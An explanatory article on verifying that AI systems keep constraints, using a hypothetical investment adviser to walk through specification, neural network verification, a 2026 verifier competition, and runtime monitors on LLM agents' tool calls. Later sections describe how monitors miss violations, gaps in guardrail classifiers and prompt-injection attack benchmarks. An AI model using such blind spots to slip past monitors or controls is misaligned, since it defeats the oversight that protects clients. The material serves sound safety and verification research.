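# Verifying that AI systems keep their constraints, and showing it to the people affected

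## What it means for an AI system to keep a constraint, and who needs to know

Verifying an AI system's constraints means checking that the system stays within limits people have set on its behaviour. A hospital may require that a dosing program never exceed a maximum dose, and a bank may require that its lending model treat two groups of applicants alike. To produce evidence about such limits, engineers can prove a property mathematically, block forbidden actions while the system runs, test the system before release, ask it to report on itself, have hardware sign a statement of which software it is running, or open the system to outside auditors. Specialists write much of this evidence for other specialists. The people whose money or medical treatment the system handles may see only a sentence on a website, and even if that sentence is true, they may not have good reason to believe it.

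### An adviser with two constraints

Suppose a firm runs an automated investment adviser that asks clients about their finances, then chooses and buys a portfolio for them. The firm sets two constraints on it.

- **C1:** the adviser never puts a risk-averse client in a high-risk portfolio.
- **C2:** the adviser never moves money before it has confirmed the client's identity.

A constraint in this sense limits what the system may do but does not require it to give good advice. For example, an adviser that left everyone's savings in cash and never made a transfer would keep both C1 and C2.

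C1 is too vague to check. It does not define which answers make a client risk-averse, or how much of a portfolio has to be in stocks before it counts as high-risk. It is also unclear whether the adviser has "put" a client in a high-risk portfolio if the portfolio was cautious when the adviser bought it and became high-risk as share prices rose. A specification resolves these ambiguities by stating the constraint precisely enough that a person or a program can decide whether a given behaviour breaks it.

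C1 adapts an example that Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, write partly as a formula:

∀x: RiskAverse(x) → LowRisk(f(x))

Here x is a client's set of answers and f(x) is the portfolio the adviser returns. The formula requires that, for every possible set of answers, if the answers are those of a risk-averse client, the portfolio is low-risk. This is stricter than C1, which allows such a client a medium-risk portfolio. The full version by Tausch and colleagues adds that a risk-seeking client may get a high-risk portfolio, and they explain it in words as a rule that *only* clients who say they are comfortable with risk get risky portfolios. The rule in words prevents a client who ticks the middle box from getting a risky portfolio, but the formula does not, unless the questionnaire classes every client as either risk-averse or risk-seeking.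 They offer the formula only as an illustration, but turning a sentence into logic can create this kind of gap.

Verification is checking that the system satisfies its specification, and validation is checking that the specification captures what people need. *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) quotes Barry Boehm's 1984 phrasing, in which verifying means asking whether we are building the product right and validating means asking whether we are building the right product. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses the words in much the same way, but warns that other authors define them differently.

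A checking method is sound if it never declares a constraint kept when the system can break it. Testing is not sound. A questionnaire with ten questions and five possible answers to each allows 9,765,625 combinations, so ten thousand test clients cover about one in a thousand. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, can cover all of them, and Song and colleagues describe its guarantee as complete given stated assumptions. The guarantee depends heavily on those assumptions. A proof of C1, for instance, may assume that every fund labelled low-risk really is. Sound methods can also reject a system that would never break the constraint.

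### One output, a sequence, or a rate

To see whether the adviser broke C1 for a particular client, an inspector needs one portfolio and the answers that led to it. To see whether a transfer of €5,000 broke C2, the inspector needs to know what came before it. That means looking at the trace, which is the recorded sequence of the system's actions and the states in which it took them. The specification for C2 is that every transfer in the trace has an identity confirmation at some earlier step.

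*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a similar rule from computer security, which forbids a system from writing to the network after reading from a file. The paper defines such a rule as a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it when every trace the system can produce is in that set. One bad trace is therefore enough to show that the adviser breaks C2, and the break happens at a definite moment, when the money leaves. Some rules about sequences, such as "the adviser eventually pays every withdrawal request", have no such moment, because the payment could always come later. A firm that wants to catch violations of that rule has to add a deadline.

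Equal treatment concerns rates across many cases. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a bank that lends to people from two groups. Suppose the bank approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from the other. Demographic parity measures the difference between the two rates, here 15 percentage points, which should be close to zero. Disparate impact measures their ratio, here 0.75, which should be close to one. Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among people who would repay the loan. A bank can satisfy equal opportunity and fail demographic parity if a smaller share of one group would repay, so "the bank treats both groups equally" is not a specification until someone chooses which measure to use.

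No single loan decision breaks a rule like this. The monitors that Henzinger and colleagues built give a running estimate of the rate, with a margin of error that narrows as decisions accumulate. *FairMon* (2026) presents a tool that does the same, which its developers connected to the European Union's public database of content-moderation decisions by large online platforms. A rejected applicant cannot show from their own case that the rates are unequal, however fully the bank explains its decision.

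### Four conditions for relying on a claim

Suppose the firm tells a client that its adviser never puts cautious investors in high-risk portfolios. The client can rely on that only if four things hold together:

1. The specification matches what people meant.
2. The system satisfies the specification.
3. The system in use is the one that somebody checked.
4. The evidence reaches the client in a form the client can understand.

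Any one of them can fail while the other three hold.

**The specification does not capture what was intended.** If the specification judges a client's risk aversion by one questionnaire answer, an adviser can keep C1 to the letter and still put a cautious person in a risky portfolio, because that person ticked the neighbouring box that day. Many people answer the question differently when asked again. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports that when interviewers put the same question to a panel of US households twice, two years apart, 41% gave a different answer the second time. The interviews fell on either side of the 2008 financial crisis, so some of those changes were real changes of mind. But in a laboratory retest after six months, with no crisis in between, a third of people still moved by two or more points on a scale from 0 to 10. The study also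 gave seven language models 800 real household profiles in which only the risk answer varied. Where a household's answer had changed, the recommended share in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model, compared with 0.6 to 4.2 points when the same prompt was sent twice.

The answer also measures only willingness to take risk, while age, income and wealth affect the capacity to take it. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, point out that a suitable recommendation has to reflect risk tolerance, age, income, investment horizon and the need for ready cash. They gave 1,000 synthetic client profiles to four OpenAI models and fitted simpler statistical models to the replies to find out which facts about a client predicted the portfolio. For most of the OpenAI models, stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight; GPT-5.4, the most capable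 of the four, spread the weight more evenly. A client of 64 who ticks "substantial risk" but needs the money next year is not risk-averse under the specification, so C1 never applies. If the firm meant C1 to keep risk away from people who cannot afford it, the specification is wrong, and reading individual recommendations will probably not reveal the error, since each one looks plausible by itself.

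**The system breaks the specification.** Suppose instead that the specification is right, and that a client who refuses all risk also enters an age of 22 and a 40-year horizon. The adviser gives those two facts so much weight that it returns a portfolio of 80% stocks. The firm tested thousands of profiles, but not this one.

Wealthfront, a real automated adviser, promised clients something its software did not do, though the promise was about taxes rather than risk. The firm sold clients' holdings at a loss to reduce their tax bills. That tax benefit disappears if the client buys the same or a nearly identical security within 30 days, known as a wash sale. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found in *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018) that the firm told clients from October 2012 to May 2016 that it monitored all their accounts to avoid wash sales. Nobody had programmed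 the software to do this, and at least 31% of enrolled accounts had wash sales. Wash sales made up only about 2.3% of the tax losses harvested between 2014 and 2016, and Wealthfront settled without admitting or denying the findings. The promise was easy to check, but the firm had no written procedure for comparing what it told clients with what the code did.

**The system in use differs from the one that somebody checked.** An engineer verifies C1 in March. In June a colleague, worried about unreliable questionnaire answers, adds a line to the model's instructions saying that clients often answer the risk question differently the next time. When Bakshi and colleagues tried a similar line, most models' advice became somewhat steadier, but the average recommendation for clients who had refused all financial risk rose from 4% stocks to 22%. Whether 22% breaks C1 depends on the limit set in the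 specification. Either way, the March result applies to an adviser that clients no longer use, and the change affected the people C1 is meant to protect.

A true statement by Betterment, another automated adviser, became false in this way. In *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023), also settled without admission, the SEC found that the firm scanned client accounts for tax losses every trading day until January 2016, then switched to alternate days. It kept promising daily scans in some of its materials until April 2019. About 25,000 clients lost roughly $1.9 million in potential tax benefits because of the undisclosed change.

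**The evidence never reaches the client.** Here C1 is well specified, the adviser keeps it, and the firm has a current proof, but the proof doesn't help the client judge whether the adviser keeps C1. Tausch and colleagues observe that a mathematical proof is as opaque to a lay person as the AI system itself. A competitor with no proof can put the same sentence on its website, and the client can't tell which firm has a proof. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) distinguishes assertion from evidence, which a person can inspect independently of whoever makes the claim, with its scope and assumptions attached. By that standard, the client has only an assertion, even though the firm has evidence.

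### Who can inspect what

Five audiences have a stake in whether the adviser keeps C1 and C2. The developer builds the system. The deployer uses it on or for other people, and is sometimes the same company as the developer. A regulator, or an auditor working for one, examines it from outside. The user is the client. The fifth audience is the people affected, some of whom never use the system.

| Audience | What they can typically inspect | What they typically cannot |
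|---|---|---|
| Developer | Code, model weights, its own test results | How each deployer sets the system up, and for which clients |
| Deployer | Client records, traces, the instructions it gives the model | The inside of a model that it rents from a developer |
| Regulator or auditor | Whatever records and access the law or a contract provides | Events that the firm never recorded |
| User | Their own answers and portfolio, and the firm's public statements | Other clients' results, and the advice another answer would have brought |
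| Affected non-user | Often only the outcome | Whether an AI system played a part |

A party with more access to a system can still miss problems with it. Bakshi and colleagues note that a deployer who tests the adviser on fixed, invented clients never sees how much the advice changes when a real person answers its questions again. At Betterment, two coding errors had switched off tax-loss harvesting for about 760 accounts whose owners had switched it on. The firm learned of one error from a client's inquiry and of the other from an outside adviser's. When the SEC's staff later asked which clients had enabled the service, Betterment could not answer for March 2016 to October 2017 because it had not kept accurate records.

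The last row of the table applies even in this example about clients, because C2 mainly protects someone absent from the conversation, the account holder whom a thief is impersonating. C1 can also involve an absent party. The survey question in the US panel covers the risk that respondents and their spouses or partners are willing to take, so one person's answer can set the risk for both.

Dykstra argues that no single explanation can serve all these audiences, because a developer needs to know what changed and on what assumptions, an auditor needs the claims with their evidence and limits, and an affected person needs to know which decision affected them and how to contest it. Sending the auditor's file to the affected person would meet a demand for transparency but wouldn't help them understand or contest the decision.

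### When the client sets the task

Someone at the firm could write down C1 and C2 before any client arrived, which is how engineers have long worked. As Srivastava and Fainekos describe it in *Safety Beyond Verification*, designers decide what a product is for, specify the properties it must have, such as a safe following distance for cruise control, and revise the design until it has them. This works less well for systems that accept open-ended tasks, even if they never change after release, because the designers do not know what users will ask for or how the system will respond. In the paper's example, the designers of a hospital robot can cap its speed and acceleration for every errand, but they cannot settle in advance whether it might take critical medication to the wrong room.

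C1 and C2 differ in the same way. Suppose the adviser becomes a general assistant, and a client tells it to get the family's money ready for a new baby. C2 still applies, much as the speed cap does, because moving money is recognisable whatever the task. C1 is harder to apply because it was a rule about portfolios. The assistant might now pay down the mortgage or borrow against the house, and nobody has decided whether either counts as a high-risk portfolio. For Srivastava and Fainekos, the question is now whether this user can safely use the system for the task they have in mind, rather than whether an implementation meets its designers' specification, and it has to be answered again after each update to the system. They want systems to work out the relevant safety properties with the user's help, and they count how to do this among the major open problems.

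Bakshi and colleagues tested something like this on a small scale. When a client's risk answer differed from the previous one, the adviser asked a single clarifying question. If the client replied that they had picked the wrong statement, the unwanted swing in advice fell from 33.5 percentage points to 1.9 on average. The models still followed changes that the client confirmed. The replies were scripted and unambiguous, but real clients' replies are often unclear. The remedy also moves part of the specification into the conversation, so an auditor needs the conversation as well as the software to check whether the adviser kept C1 for that client.

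## Mathematical proofs that cover every permitted input

A mathematical proof can cover every set of answers a client could give only if the adviser is a fixed mathematical function and somebody has written the constraint in terms of the function's inputs and outputs. A neural network is such a function. It multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple operation to each sum, and repeats this over several layers.

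### Searching for a client who breaks C1

Suppose the adviser's network takes two numbers between 0 and 1: x1, the client's stated risk tolerance, and x2, how long the client can leave the money invested. It returns a risk score for the portfolio:

f = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The firm records a client as risk-averse when x1 is 0.3 or less, and its specification for C1 is that every such client scores below 0.7.

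To check this, an engineer gives a program called a verifier the opposite statement: some client has x1 between 0 and 0.3, x2 between 0 and 1, and a score of 0.7 or more. If the verifier finds such a client, it returns their answers as a counterexample, and anyone with the network can confirm it by running the network on them. If the verifier shows that no such client exists, it has proved C1 for the whole range. If it runs out of time, or its estimates are too coarse, it returns "unknown", which is not evidence either way.

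The verifier can't try every client, because x1 and x2 can take infinitely many values, so it works out how large f could get. The method that needs the least computation tracks the smallest and largest possible value at each step. Here x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 1.3, and x2 − x1 lies between −0.3 and 1. After the ReLUs, the two terms lie in [0, 1.3] and [0, 1], so f is at most 1.3 − 0 = 1.3. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that f stays within a limit of 0.7. It is loose because interval bounds treat the two terms as independent, although both depend on the same two answers. The first term reaches 1.3 only for a client with x1 = 0.3 and x2 = 1, and for that client the second term is 0.7, not 0.

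Linear bound propagation keeps that fact by carrying formulas in x1 and x2 through the network. The input to the first ReLU is never negative, so this ReLU does nothing and the term is simply x1 + x2. The input to the second can have either sign. The verifier replaces this ReLU with a straight line that lies below it, using the fact that ReLU(z) ≥ αz for any α between 0 and 1. This gives

f ≤ (x1 + x2) − α(x2 − x1) = (1 + α)x1 + (1 − α)x2 ≤ 1.3 − 0.7α

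With α = 0 the bound is 1.3 again. With α = 1 it is 0.6, which proves C1. The result depends on choosing a good line, and the best tools search for one automatically. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) presents zonotopes as an efficient step beyond intervals. Zonotopes also keep track of shared inputs. The usual zonotope rule encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines. In this example their slope is about 0.77 and the bound is 0.76, slightly too high to prove C1.

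Branch and bound removes the need for a line by splitting the problem at the second ReLU:

- If x2 ≥ x1, then f = (x1 + x2) − (x2 − x1) = 2x1, which is at most 0.6.
- If x2 < x1, the second term is zero and f = x1 + x2. Since x2 is smaller than x1, this is less than 2x1, so again f is below 0.6.

Every client falls under one case or the other, so C1 holds. The verifier has to use the condition x2 < x1 in the second case, because without it the bound on x1 + x2 goes back to 1.3.

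A good choice of line made splitting unnecessary for C1, but a line is not always enough. Suppose the firm also requires that the score never fall below zero. The verifier now needs a line above the ReLU, and the tightest one proves only that f ≥ −0.23. Splitting proves the requirement, because f is 2x1 in one case and x1 + x2 in the other, and neither can be negative.

Splitting a ReLU whose input can have either sign may double the number of cases, so 300 such ReLUs could produce 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Verifiers rarely have to split every unit, because good bounds let them resolve most branches early.

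### Clients outside the proof

A client with x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0.5 scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is above the limit. The proof is still correct, because it covers only clients with x1 up to 0.3.

This matters if the client is actually cautious but ticked a higher box that day. The firm can use the same mathematics to calculate how large an error of this kind C1 can absorb. When x2 ≥ x1, the score is 2x1, so it stays below 0.7 until x1 reaches 0.35. A cautious client whose recorded tolerance is too high by more than 0.05 may therefore lose the protection of C1, even with a better verifier.

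Errors in the other direction don't break C1, but they can still leave a client with a portfolio they didn't want. If the firm records an adventurous investor as 0.2, the adviser gives them a score of at most 0.4, as the network's specification requires.

### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers have compared verifiers at an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the latest results. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and the organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing. A wrong answer loses 150 points, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than about 94% of the time. The organisers then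 rescale the points so that the best tool on each set of problems gets 100.

Thirteen tools entered the competition. α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won. It runs linear bounds and branch and bound on graphics processors, and it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, from Stony Brook University, solved 3,108, and the French tool PyRAT solved 2,679. A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting, produced only 544 proofs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools the year before under the same scoring, and α,β-CROWN also won that year.

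These are some of the problem sets, with the winner's results:

| Problem set | What the network does | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classifies sentences that another model has turned into numbers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | Advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| ViT | Classifies images with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
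| CIFAR-100 | Classifies images into 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | Classifies images into 200 categories | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifies larger photographs | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters (weights and similar fixed numbers) in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner proved every property of the largest network, but some of those properties let only a single pixel vary. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but much harder to verify, because their internal operations are more complicated than ReLUs. Most language models are also transformers, but these ones have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

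The 94% also depends on the mix of problems. Nearly a third come from safeNLP, whose network is tiny. The winning team proposed seven of the 24 problem sets, though it removed many easy problems from some of them. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 problems in a set of image classifiers chosen to include some that it had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. In a set of 45 problems on traffic-sign networks, it found 36 counterexamples, and no tool produced a proof for any of the problems.

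Eight tools gave wrong answers, which include reports of a violation without a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94 and nnenum 58. The winner gave one, on a set of 60 problems designed to test verifiers with hard-to-find counterexamples. It solved 59 of them but scored lower on that set than Vibecheck, which solved 53 and made no mistakes.

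There may be other errors that nobody caught. The organisers usually don't know the right answer to a problem, so they accept a claimed proof unless some tool produces a valid counterexample. On the transformer problems, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200, while the next best tool had 123. ACT came tenth overall and had ten wrong answers on other sets. It got full marks on this one because nobody produced a counterexample. But the people who made the set had already removed the problems where a standard attack finds a counterexample, and they warn that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT may have a better method or a bug, and we can't tell which from the competition results.

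Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a tool can report that a property is proved without supplying a proof that another program can check. Ladner and colleagues list checkable proofs as a long-term goal. Until then, an auditor has to trust the tool's result.

### When the program rounds its numbers

Most verification algorithms are designed for exact real numbers. But the program a firm runs uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so it rounds after almost every operation.

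In exact arithmetic, the toy adviser's score for a risk-averse client is never above 0.6. But for x1 = 0.3 and x2 = 1, ordinary 64-bit arithmetic gives 0.6000000000000001. This doesn't matter with a limit of 0.7, but if the firm had set the limit at exactly 0.6, the program would break the rule despite a valid proof. Changing the order of the additions can also change the last digits, so two correct implementations of the same network can give different results for a client on the boundary.

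In earlier years, the competition dealt with this by accepting counterexamples that missed the specification by no more than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed the property being checked, so one tool could prove the original property while another produced a counterexample to the loosened one, and both could count as correct.

Under the 2026 rules, the input of a counterexample must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers then run the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output also breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and overrides any claimed proof. If the output is within 0.0001 of breaking it, the tool that found it still gets full points, but tools that claimed a proof are not penalised. This makes the scoring reproducible, but the organisers acknowledge that it can't settle borderline cases for every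 implementation, because their own reference program rounds too.

A firm can guard against rounding errors by proving its property with a margin, or by using a verifier that accounts for them. PyRAT's developers say their verifier does this on ordinary processors. The proof still has to match the hardware and software the firm uses, and an update to either can change the rounding even if the weights stay the same.

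### From these networks to language models

If the adviser is a chatbot built on a language model, the model's size is already a problem. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, argues that even a very small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters.

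The number of possible inputs is also a problem. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^47 possible inputs of only ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only query the model may have to try every input in the worst case, and concludes that practical verification needs a structured set of inputs. For example, if the firm lets clients answer only the ten multiple-choice questions and puts the answers into a fixed prompt, there are fewer than ten million possible prompts. The firm could run all of them, but the result would count as a proof only if the model always gave the same reply to the same prompt. If clients can type freely, there are far too many possible prompts to run.

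Some researchers have worked directly on language models, with much weaker results than C1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and tries to certify that a tiny change to the numbers representing a text will not change the model's next token. For one of the maximum change sizes tested, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. A smaller safety factor raised this to 54%, but the larger one was needed to eliminate false certificates. Since testing determined which factor was large enough, I would not call the method strictly sound. Its certificates also cover only the next token, so they do not guarantee anything about the investment advice in a whole conversation.

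Another option is to verify a small part of the system. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) studies guardrail classifiers, which screen prompts and block harmful ones. Its method draws regions around the model's internal representations of known harmful prompts, then checks whether the classifier flags every point inside. A classifier built on GPT-2 failed this check, though such classifiers can do well in ordinary tests. A softer version of the check measures what share of a statistical model of harmful prompts the classifier provably catches. The share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT, an older language model. A more cautious threshold raised BERT's share to 100%, but presumably also blocked more harmless prompts. These percentages describe the statistical model, and a new kind of harmful prompt may fall outside it.

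*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also aims for an upper bound on the probability of an unsafe output, rather than a proof that one can never occur. For C1 that would be a different promise, because a firm with a million risk-averse clients and a proven failure rate of at most one in ten thousand could still put a hundred of them in high-risk portfolios.

### Proving safety against a model of the world

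C1 limits which portfolio the adviser chooses. Clients probably care more about what happens to their money afterwards, and no proof about the network alone can cover that. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to prove things about outcomes. Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
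- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose the firm wants to guarantee that no risk-averse client loses more than 10% in a year. It could use a crude world model in which stocks can fall by up to 50% and cash keeps its value. A portfolio with at most 20% in stocks and the rest in cash then loses at most 10%. The firm doesn't have to predict the market, but the guarantee fails if stocks fall by 60%.

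In their proposal, Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of their guarantees, from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read and check. They count levels 8 and above as strong, and these levels include sound upper bounds on the probability of failure as well as proofs that failure is impossible. World models range from black-box simulators to models formally derived from physics.

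The main objection is that no world model will be accurate enough. Hatfield-Dodds says that the approach moves the problem without solving it, since somebody now has to show that the world model matches the world. His example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. He thinks such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

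Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection and give several replies, one of which is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This helps only when ε is very small. Over a thousand steps, the guarantee is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9% if it is one in a million. Somebody also has to estimate ε from observation, so the final figure is no more certain than that estimate.

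They also argue that accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would itself need one. This argument seems weaker to me than it first looks.

A safety proof has to cover every route in advance, whereas a planner needs only one route that works and can correct its mistakes along the way. The planner's model may also be impossible for humans to inspect, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accuracy and interpretability may conflict in models of human behaviour.

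Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down. Hatfield-Dodds could agree with this and still doubt that the formal proof is worth the effort. That probably depends on the case. Dalrymple and colleagues list DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easier early projects. A proof could cover checking an order against a list of known sequences, because that only involves comparing strings of letters, but proving that an arbitrary sequence is harmless requires a model of the human body.

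People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a whole set of possible human behaviours and proving the property for each, much as the crude market model allows any fall up to 50%. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the proposal, is concerned with AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they could exploit human psychology. A commenter on that defence asks how anyone would construct a set that is sure to include everything people might do. If the set leaves something out, the proof is unsound, but if it includes almost anything, hardly any useful system will pass. The commenter also asks how much economically valuable work would remain if AI systems that are unsafe to talk to could do only tasks with formally checkable answers. Another commenter, on a second copy of the post, doubts most of the programme but thinks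 AI could help to secure software.

### What changes when AI systems write the proofs

Formal proofs have always taken a lot of skilled labour. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI systems to take over much of it, and AI systems now write machine-checked proofs. Nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote a proof, because a separate program checks every step, and this program can be as short as a few hundred lines.

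Such proofs help most with ordinary software. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues describe translating a program into another language and proving that both versions do the same thing. The code around the adviser, such as the part that blocks a transfer until identity has been checked, is also well suited to proof.

Cheaper labour helps less with the network itself. Daggitt (2026), in slides for a talk on formal methods, explains that just writing a network into a proof assistant, a program that checks such proofs, may crash the program. Even small networks have tens of millions of parameters, and PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building them, has more than 3,500 types of operation. Cheaper labour also doesn't remove the exponential number of cases, although AI systems can write better verifiers. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.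 It came second in the 2026 competition with no recorded wrong answers, and solved slightly fewer problems than α,β-CROWN on the same kinds of network.

Another possibility is to replace the network with code that is easier to verify. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes an automated method that analyzed a network trained to add numbers and produced a Python program that did the same, which led to a proof that the program adds any numbers correctly. He calls it a toy example. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit code will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Explicit code might do well enough for an adviser that asks ten multiple-choice questions, but a chatbot that discusses a family's finances is a much harder case.

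Addition also has a specification that nobody disputes. For the adviser, somebody has to decide whether 0.7 is the right limit and which facts about a client should count. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help by finding cases where two candidate specifications disagree. For C1, the 64-year-old who needs the money next year would be such a case. An AI system could then prove that the adviser satisfies whichever version the firm picks, but the firm could not use the proof to decide which one to pick.

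## Checks on each action while the system runs

The proof that the toy adviser keeps C1 was short because its network takes two numbers and returns one. If the firm replaces that network with a language model that chats with clients and handles their money, nobody can prove much about what the model will write. But the model can move money only by sending ordinary software a tool call, which is a structured request such as "transfer €5,000 from Ana's account". Developers use the word agent for a language model that works through a task by issuing tool calls and reading the results.

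A tool call is much easier to check than the model that produced it. It specifies an action, an account and an amount, and a short program can compare these with a rule before the call runs. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, check agents at this point because an agent's reasoning affects the outside world only through its tool calls. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes such checks as a complement to proof rather than a replacement for it.

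For C1, a monitor can calculate the risk score of every portfolio the model proposes and block the purchase of any that scores 0.7 or more for a risk-averse client. This works for a model of any size, because the monitor doesn't depend on the model's internals. But a proof would establish before launch that the adviser never proposes such a portfolio, whereas the monitor only stops the purchase, which may leave the client with no portfolio. The monitor also doesn't cover advice. If the chatbot persuades a cautious client to buy a risky fund elsewhere, there is no tool call for the monitor to block.

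### A monitor for C2

C2 is about the order of events, so its formula needs temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Xiao and colleagues use a version for finite traces, which suits agents because every session ends. In this logic, G p means p holds at every step, F p means p holds at some step, and p U q ("p until q") means q holds at some step and p holds at every step before that.

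Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, write rules like C2 with a variant called weak until, or W, which allows for q never happening. In their notation, C2 is the following formula, which has to hold for every client c:

¬transfer(c) W confirmed(c)

Here transfer(c) is true at a step where money leaves c's account, and confirmed(c) is true at a step where an identity check on c succeeds. The formula forbids transfers from the account until a check succeeds, and forbids them for the whole session if none does. Plain U would be wrong because it requires a check to succeed at some point, so a session in which a client only asked for their balance and was never checked would break the rule.

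Software can compile the formula into a machine with a few states. For C2 it needs three per client. The account starts out locked, and a successful identity check unlocks it. A transfer from a locked account puts the machine in the state "broken", which it never leaves. Here are two short traces:

| Step | Trace that keeps C2 | State | Trace that breaks C2 | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up Ana's balance | Locked | Look up Ana's balance | Locked |
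| 2 | Check Ana's identity: confirmed | Unlocked | Transfer €5,000 from Ana's account | Broken |
| 3 | Transfer €5,000 from Ana's account | Unlocked | Check Ana's identity: confirmed | Broken |

If the monitor runs live, it checks the early transfer when the agent proposes it and blocks it. The money stays put, and the agent can check Ana's identity and try again. If someone runs the monitor afterwards on a stored trace, it reports the violation at step 2, but the money has already gone. Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, uses the same compiled formula for live and later checks, so an auditor with the stored traces could repeat the firm's check without access to the model. The client normally sees neither the traces nor the formula, and at most notices that a transfer was refused.

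Finite traces also help with rules that have no definite moment of violation, such as "the adviser eventually pays every withdrawal request". During the session, ContrAgent treats an unpaid request as pending. If the session ends without payment, the request becomes a violation, but by then there is no action left to block. Anand and colleagues therefore treat "end the session" as one more call, which their monitor blocks while a duty is outstanding.

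### A confirmation logged for the wrong client

Suppose Ben opens a chat and asks to move €5,000 out of Ana's account. The adviser asks for identification, and Ben sends his own passport. The identity service confirms that the passport is genuine, but a bug files the confirmation under the account they are discussing, which is Ana's. The trace now contains these entries:

1. Look up Ana's balance.
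2. Check Ana's identity: confirmed.
3. Transfer €5,000 from Ana's account.

This trace is identical to the one that keeps C2, so the monitor allows the transfer and Ben gets Ana's money, even though the formula is right and the monitor has no bug.

If the software had logged the confirmation under Ben's name, the monitor would have stopped the transfer, because the formula tracks each client separately. If the formula left out the client, one client's confirmation would allow transfers for all of them. Anand and colleagues make the same point with a travel agent that must check a route's distance before booking it, where a check on Toronto–Chicago must not count for Toronto–Montreal.

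Often the trace is incomplete rather than wrong. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran a temporal-logic monitor over agent runs that other researchers had recorded to study attacks. The monitor checked five general rules, including one that prohibited payments without earlier approval. On AgentDojo, a collection of attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads, the rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks but also 29.3% of the 123 harmless runs. None of the 6,899 runs contained an approval, so the payment rule treated every payment as a violation.

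A rule that used more of the trace did better. On the banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues flagged only payments to people who had not appeared earlier in the client's account records. False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, though detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. That comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but the improvement also appeared when they pooled 700 runs from many models.

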